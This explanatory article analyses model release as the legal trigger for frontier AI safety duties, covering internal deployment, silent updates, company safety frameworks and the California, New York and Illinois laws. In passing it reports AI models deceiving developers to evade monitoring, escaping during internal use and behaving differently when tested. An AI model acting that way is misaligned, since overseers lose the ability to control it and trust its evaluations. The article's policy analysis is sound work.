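# Model release as the legal trigger for AI safety duties

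## How a model is built, released and changed

A release trigger is a legal rule that starts a developer's safety duties when it offers a new or substantially changed AI model to people outside the company. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use such a rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. All four require the developer to produce a safety document at or around release.

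The rule that safety duties begin at release comes from the regulation of ordinary products. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the assumptions that came with it: development ends before use begins, the danger comes from outside users, and duties attach when the product enters the market. Most household goods fit these assumptions, but AI models often fit them poorly, because the company that built a model may use it internally first, release it to outsiders in stages and keep changing it while people use it.

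### From the first training run to release

Developers start by gathering and cleaning enormous amounts of text, code and images. In pre-training, the large first training run, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights after each error. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal parts influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

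Training has no single end point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six open models, describes training in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that the previous stage produced. Between pre-training and post-training, the developers ran several rounds of "mid-training", and for their largest model they chose to continue from the last of those checkpoints. Other companies divide training differently. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces guidance from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness, which defines a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model and allows for developers using different terms. A legislator who wanted to attach a duty to "the end of training" would first have to specify which stage that meant.

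Post-training covers everything developers do after the large first training run, called pre-training, to shape the model's abilities and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, judging them by human preferences or, for mathematics and code, by whether the answer is correct. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Post-training takes much less computing than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and larger pre-training runs. Developers can apply fine-tuning and reinforcement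 learning to a model that is already on sale, so its release date has become a poorer guide to when it acquires its abilities.

The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Such a product usually also has a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation, and it may include tools, which are software the model can operate. Filters, prompts and tools are separate from the model's weights, so the developer can change them without any training.

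Staff may use the model well before customers can. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, when the system already does real work. The internal version can differ considerably from the one sold to customers. Some companies run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read private code or start new training runs. In its August 2026 statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

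Anthropic describes one such case in its document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early signs during training worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later offered the model to a few partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, and decided against general release. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counts only one earlier model that a developer at first withheld entirely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2.

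In a staged rollout, a developer opens a model to successively larger groups. The rollout usually ends in general release, through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

Developers commonly publish a system card with a major model, describing that model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its models. It sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also commits the company to report regularly on the combined risk of all its models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model that it did not make generally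 available. Anthropic dropped the section heading "Release decision process" from that card, partly because its risk assessment also informs decisions about whether and how to continue training.

### After release

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of methods for updating large models, describes how capabilities can change during continued pre-training, during post-training and after deployment, when a system can adapt to new inputs and feedback. Once a model is in service, its developer can alter the weights, the tools, the safeguards, the system prompt and the computing power spent on each answer. More computing power lets many current models write out more intermediate reasoning steps before they reply, which helps them solve harder problems. A silent update is a change that the developer keeps from users and regulators.

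Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show how a product can get worse without any change to the model's weights. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, as it explained in an engineering post, long waits made the interface look frozen. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers using the desktop version could not alter this default. According to LeadDev, a bug on 26 March made the model repeatedly discard its reasoning history in the middle of a session, and on 16 April the company changed the system prompt. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April. Users had complained for six weeks, but their accounts did not match because, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, while the underlying model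 stayed the same. As far as anyone has reported, the changes did not make the product dangerous, but they are good evidence that outsiders could tell something had changed and needed the company to work out what.

The last stage is retirement. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps in the life of a machine-learning system, ending with archival and decommissioning. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that others run from downloaded weights.

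### An invented model

Alder is a hypothetical model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. Its developer, also hypothetical, earns more than $500 million a year.

| Day | What happens | Who has access | What changes in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using Alder every day | Staff | Nothing |
| 60 | Forty outside organisations get access | Staff and the forty organisations | Nothing |
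| 90 | The company releases Alder to all, with a system card | Everyone | Nothing |
| 120 | The company applies a post-training update and does not announce it | Everyone | Weights |
| 150 | Alder gains a tool for operating computers | Everyone | Tools |
| 200 | The company quadruples the default computing budget per answer | Everyone | Computing power per answer |

The first sixty days are internal deployment, the first ninety together make up a staged rollout, and day 120 is a silent update.

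### The parts and kinds of trigger

A legal trigger consists of an event, an object that the event happens to, someone who decides that it has happened, a duty, and a penalty for neglecting the duty. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains all five. The event is deployment, which roughly means making the model available to a third party for use. The object is a frontier model, either new or "substantially modified". The duty is to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, and a system card with the required contents is enough.

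The developer decides whether a modification is substantial. The act sets no threshold, but it requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to describe in their safety frameworks how they determine that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also provide a basic report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

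Legislators choose which event triggers a developer's duties, and it need not be release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied duties to the start of training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts the earlier bill's duties before training with SB 53's duties at deployment. Under SB 1047's timing, Alder's developer would have had duties before day 0.

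SB 53 uses all four kinds of trigger. Its release trigger applies to Alder on day 90. Whether it applies on day 60 depends on why the forty organisations got access, because the act excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. The change trigger could apply on day 120, 150 or 200 if the company judges that day's change substantial.

A calendar trigger makes a duty fall due on a date, whatever has happened to the model. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state could receive such a summary before Alder had any outside users. An incident trigger creates a duty when something goes wrong. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as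 a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty could arise on day 10 or day 210.

The advantage of using release as the trigger is that outsiders can see it. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on the market generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas internal deployment generates none of these. Anyone can check whether Alder has a system card on day 90, but people outside the company can't tell that day 120 was different from day 119 unless the model's behaviour shifts enough for users to notice.

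### The tested object and the object in use

A release trigger yields information about a model at one moment, and that information stays valid only while people use the same model the developer tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a developer's model and reports on it, and the developer then deploys the same model. On this account, the report remains valid until the next update, when testers evaluate again.

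The essay is mainly about continual learning, in which a model's weights would change during use, so users would meet M′ and then M″. In its example, a coding assistant learns from people who object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, though nobody has attacked it. The essay acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not arrived for frontier models and is probably some way off.

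The assumption already fails in more ordinary ways, and keeping the weights fixed does less to prevent this than the essay suggests. Alder's system card matches the product for only its first thirty days in service, because the weights change on day 120. On day 150 the weights stay the same, but the model can now use a mouse and keyboard, which the tests did not cover because they were run when it could only write text. On day 200 the weights and tools stay the same, but every answer gets four times the computing. The card may not match what staff used before release either, since for up to ninety days they worked with what may have been an earlier version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, its test results come from the final version, with safeguards, unless noted otherwise, but several of the problematic actions it describes came from earlier internal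 versions.

Even a model that never changed could behave in ways its tests did not reveal. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A different legal trigger could catch the three changes to Alder after day 90, because they are a problem of timing, but it would not close the evaluation gap.

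## How testing before release moved from company practice into law

AI companies wrote rules for testing frontier models two years before California passed SB 53. Those early rules required staff to test a model during training as well as before release. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the policy it published in September 2023, and OpenAI's framework of that December has much the same structure as an outline ARC Evals had posted. Google DeepMind published a third framework in May 2024.

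### Testing by growth and by the calendar

Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that point fell in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training techniques had never improved. If a company doubles the computing it uses for a training run and also finds a method that gets the same result from half as much, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic proposed to estimate it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

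The policy also included a safety margin, as Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried the company. A model that narrowly missed the warning could quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much again (6 ÷ 4) to reach that level. Training could therefore continue while staff did the slow work of testing. The company would pause training if the warning came before it had the necessary security in place.

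Anthropic tested models during training because it worried about harm from merely possessing a model, as well as harm from people using it. A thief might steal the model, or it might escape during internal use, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from possession. The three-month rule covered fine-tuning and new tools. If Alder's developer had tested every three months from day 0, its test on about day 180 would have examined the silent update of day 120 and the computer-operating tool of day 150, whether or not it thought either change was substantial.

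OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a smaller step between tests. The company undertook to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not define effective compute or set an interval in months, although the safety team tests monthly in one of the framework's imagined scenarios. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

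Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was more tentative, saying the company was "aiming to" test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It defined effective compute as a measure combining model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and computing. It estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. The margin between the warning and the dangerous level was also sixfold, the same as the interval between tests. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test could therefore reach the dangerous level by the next, leaving no time for the testing itself.

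Within eight months, then, three companies with the same problem had picked steps of two, four and six.

### Promises to governments

Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. The signatories, later joined by four more companies, promised to publish such policies and to assess their models' risks across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The promise to test before release was therefore firm, but each company could decide how much testing to do earlier.

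Government testers also began to time their work to model releases. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the United States followed with its own. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it. These arrangements were voluntary. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already offered governments access "for model releases". This timing suited both sides, because a release gives a company a reason to ask for an outside opinion and gives testers a finished model to examine. Neither institute had a comparable occasion to test models that companies used only internally.

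### The companies' own rules drift towards release

The numerical triggers did not last long. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rules of twelve companies as they stood that December, so readers can compare the first three frameworks with their successors.

| Company | First framework | Version in force in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test at every 4x in effective compute and every three months | Full assessment if a model is 4x ahead of the last one fully assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have built up |
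| OpenAI | Test at any rise above 2x, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Covers every frontier model planned for external release, plus other new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet dealt with |
| Google DeepMind | Aim to test at every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Risk assessment at first external release, and again if abilities or performance rise materially |

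Anthropic changed its rule first. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the multiple at four but lengthened the interval from three months to six, and a model now needed a full assessment if it reached either mark. Otherwise, it needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asked for it. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of fine-tuning and better prompting. Its 2026 policy sets an interval of three to six months for its reports on combined risk, independent of any release.

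OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in its April 2025 revision. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Effective compute covers such gains in principle, but somebody has to estimate them, which gets harder as less of the improvement comes from the large training run. OpenAI's new list went beyond release to include powerful agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) deployed only inside the company, and existing models whose conditions of use changed significantly, for instance because customers could now fine-tune them.

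Some companies kept the older approach. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aimed to test quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised a first-stage assessment at least every six months, as well as checks during training and before deployment. But two of the three companies that had invented the compute trigger no longer used it. When California's legislature took up the subject again in 2025, OpenAI's framework, one possible model for a law, was organised mainly around deployment.

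### California: from the start of training to release

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, tied duties to the start of training. It would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would also have required annual audits by independent assessors and set penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics thought the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development.

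The duties before training resembled a voluntary commitment Anthropic had made a year earlier to have security measures in place before it trained a model at its next risk level, but a state would enforce these duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of experts to advise on them. He did not cite the timing of the duties as a reason for the veto, but his concern with where people use a system pointed towards duties at deployment rather than during training.

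The experts reported in June 2025. By Future of Privacy Forum's account, they emphasised protection for whistleblowers and alignment with leading safety practices, which in this field were largely the companies' own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared two days before the legislature's final vote, presents the new bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations through "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Wiener wrote this bill too. Although Newsom had criticised the use of a computing threshold and not the duties before training, the new bill kept the threshold and dropped the duties.

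The committee's analysis also lists what the bill's supporters gave up during 2025 "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Under the final bill, only the state receives summaries of those assessments, in confidence, so the public learns about a model's risks when the company releases it.

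Anthropic supported the bill at that stage. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a computer industry association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

### New York and Congress: permission to release

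New York's legislature tied its duty to release from the start, but that duty went much further than disclosure. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, and the state could argue in court that they were not. Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, by contrast, a developer can release a model even if its published assessment is alarming.

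Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced the duty to have safeguards in place before deployment with disclosure requirements, lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to California's. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, who called the original duty "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces, understates the changes by describing them as "certain clarifications", among them a requirement to publish frameworks with standardised criteria "to promote transparency".

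Hochul did not explain in the memo why the ban on unreasonable risk was dropped. Eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Federal pressure and the convenience of matching California are plausible influences on the final text, but both are only inferences from the timing.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is closer to a licensing law. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part before deploying them, or face penalties of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill has not become law. Like New York's first text, it shows that a law triggered by release can go beyond requiring a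 company to publish a document and forbid the release until the company passes a test.

### Imitation or bargaining

There is good evidence for part of a simple story of path dependence (early choices narrowing later ones), in which companies tested before release, governments asked to join in, and legislators wrote existing practice into law. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", and its 2024 revision named being "exportable" as one of three principles. California's SB 53 relies on two documents that companies already published, the safety framework and the system card. METR identifies nine elements common to the company policies, and five of them are among the topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards, internal governance and procedures for updating the framework.

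That list omits the other four, which are the conditions for halting deployment, the conditions for halting development, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and the timing and frequency of those tests. By METR's count, nine companies had published conditions for halting deployment and eight had published conditions for halting development, so legislators had plenty of examples to copy. Most of the commitments they left out could stop or delay a company's work.

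Bargaining explains those omissions better than imitation does. California's legislature had passed a bill by the same senator only a year earlier that imposed duties before training, so lawmakers knew of that alternative. The governor rejected that bill, and its successor lost audits, higher penalties and public reporting on internal models while its supporters sought to reduce opposition. New York's legislature passed a binding standard but gave it up in negotiations with the governor.

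The two explanations overlap, though, because existing practice affects what each side will concede. Companies already published documents when they released models. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied model cards, an earlier name for system cards, to "significant new models", and the company planned to share test results after deployment where possible, even though it tested during training. A law that requires disclosure at release adds little to what the leading developers were already doing, so they had little reason to fight it.

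Effective compute was also hard to use as a legal trigger because companies defined it differently, and an official could not check a company's estimate without detailed knowledge of its training methods. The state laws instead count raw computing operations, and only to decide which models they cover. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the early frameworks because it calls for signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development.

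Compute triggers could still gain legal force in California through developers' own frameworks. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that included a fourfold compute rule would have to follow it. The company could later remove the rule if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

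## What California, New York and Illinois require at release

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, except for Illinois's framework and audit duties, which begin a year later. All three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York and Illinois took their definitions from California's law. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

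### Which models the California act covers

The 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for post-training. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, so the company can sell the model without a transparency report. If it adds 1 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning a few months later, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26, and the model its customers already use becomes a frontier model. The company would probably owe a report when it ships that version. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, confirms that post-training could push a model across the threshold even if pre-training did not.

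Computing that a model uses to answer questions does not count. It is also doubtful whether the act covers distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's original bill covered models distilled from frontier models, but according to Cooley the 2026 amendment removed them, and California's act never mentioned them. A developer could therefore transfer much of a frontier model's ability to a smaller model without having to file a report for it.

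A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold. From then on, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using and deploying a model, but the public report on a particular model is due only at deployment.

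### What counts as deployment

Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. One customer is enough, so the duty can arise long before a general launch. Publishing the weights also counts, since strangers can then copy and modify the model. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so internal use falls outside the definition. But the act does not define "third party", and contractors or sister companies could be harder to classify.

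The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a developer would have to report on its risk assessments before outside testers could help with them. The exception plainly covers a government institute that examines a model for a few weeks before launch. It is harder to apply to a staged rollout, where a bank with early access might use the model to write software and also send the developer bug reports. The act does not specify whether the bank's or the developer's purpose matters, or how to rank two purposes. The developer first judges whether the exception applies, and an outsider would need to know the terms of access to dispute that judgement.

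Anthropic's limited offer of Claude Mythos Preview to partners for defensive security work was a narrow release that probably counts under the act. Partners searching their own software for flaws looks more like use than evaluation, so the act very likely required a report. Anthropic did publish a system card.

### The report and the tests behind it

Every frontier developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Readers learn almost nothing about the model's dangers from that list. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework.

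The act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not itself order any testing. At deployment, the developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under the framework. The developer therefore chooses which tests to run, on which version of the model, and how long before release. If its framework calls for no biological-weapons test on a certain kind of model, the developer can truthfully omit one from its summary and report that no outside evaluator took part.

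The legal force of the report depends on what the company has promised. A company that promises to test every new model for biological dangers risks a penalty if it skips the test, while one that promises to test "where appropriate" risks much less, so the act gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The act limits this somewhat by requiring a framework to address ten listed topics and letting the Attorney General sue over a document that does not comply. But it sets no standard for how strict a company's rules on those topics must be.

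The words "before, or concurrently with" mean there is no waiting period. A developer can post the report and open the model to customers in the same minute. It does not have to file the report with the state, and no official has to approve it. Because a system card suffices, a company that already published thorough cards can continue as before, but it now faces a penalty if it leaves something out.

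The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would harm public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Who decides that a model has changed

The act leaves every frontier developer to decide when a model is "substantially modified", but only large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide.

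A company could adopt a numerical rule, such as a new report after every fourfold rise in training compute, or let an executive decide. If it considers an update and finds it minor, it does not have to say so or even keep a record. Users therefore can't tell whether the company weighed an update carefully or never thought about it.

The act requires courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes, so a judge might reject a rule that no update ever counts. A less extreme rule would probably stand, because the act contains no other definition for a judge to apply.

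### Duties that do not wait for release

A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, whether or not it has released anything.

Internal use can also create duties. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Extensive internal use before release thus calls for the same kind of review as release, and a large developer that skipped a review its framework promised would be breaking the law. However, the developer publishes nothing about the model at that point. The act doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the share of the company's work it does, or how much it does unsupervised.

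New York's act contains the same clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases it as a duty to review safeguards before extensive internal use. The statutory wording is a little weaker, because it makes the review part of the decision to use a model extensively, and internal use can spread from a few researchers to the whole company without anyone making that decision.

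Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. This clause omits the word "extensively", so it also covers light use. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Here too, the content of the assessments depends on the company's framework.

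Incident reports apply to every frontier developer, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
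- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last category of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. If a thief copied Alder's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not be reportable. The 24-hour report for imminent danger goes to a suitable authority, such as the police.

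### New York and Illinois compared with California

Governor Hochul signed New York's amendment on 27 March 2026. It replaced the article that the legislature had passed in 2025 with a new one, printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
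|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same; large developers' summaries must be machine-readable |
| Access that is not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Also mainly for researching it |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the regulator agrees to |
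| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

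The release trigger is almost identical in the three states. Illinois adds the word "researching", which makes it easier for a developer to give a university lab access without publishing a report. None of the three acts defines a substantial modification.

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and Illinois uses the same test. A company that investigated for two weeks before reaching a conclusion could comply in California and be late in the other two states.

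New York and Illinois also have a trigger before release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and contains nothing about the model or its risks. The regulator can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. A year of fines would come to $365,000, plus the unpaid fees, a modest sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

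California and Illinois both forbid retaliation against safety staff and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no such protections, because the amendment removed its section on whistleblowers. These protections matter for internal use and silent updates, because employees may be the only people who know about them.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules take effect in 2027, and its framework and audit requirements in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date, so the act's general effective date of 1 January 2027 should apply. During 2027, then, a large developer will have to summarise assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, since California and New York will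 already require one.

### The Illinois audit

In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Supporters of California's act gave up an audit requirement in 2025, and New York's legislature dropped one from its act in 2026. The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

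The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audit does not cover incident reports, which fall under a different section. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published, but it may require the auditor to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

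This is the only provision in the three acts that requires a company to give an outsider internal access to check its compliance. An auditor could compare the company's updates during the year with its own definition of a substantial modification and ask why it had issued no report. The answer could come a year or more after the update. The auditor has no duty to test the model or judge whether the company's definition is good, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably pass.

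Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires.

### Rules, amendments and enforcement

New York's regulator has more power to change these duties than California's. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may adopt rules to implement the act, including further reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly use that power to define "substantial modification". California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt rules only on which federal incident-reporting standards can replace the state's own.

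By late November 2026, DIGIT had prepared for the act to take effect without changing the release trigger. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state had opened a registration portal and issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries. The article gives the same timing for the transparency report as the statute does. In September, Hochul said her government was considering additions to the law, including emergency shut-off mechanisms for models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

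New York's act no longer requires an audit, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and review companies' frameworks with DIGIT.

California's duties had not changed since enactment as of July 2026, when a National Law Review guide to SB 53 described them. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies. The act does not require it to recommend updates to the definitions of "deploy" or "substantially modified", although modifications are particularly hard for outsiders to verify.

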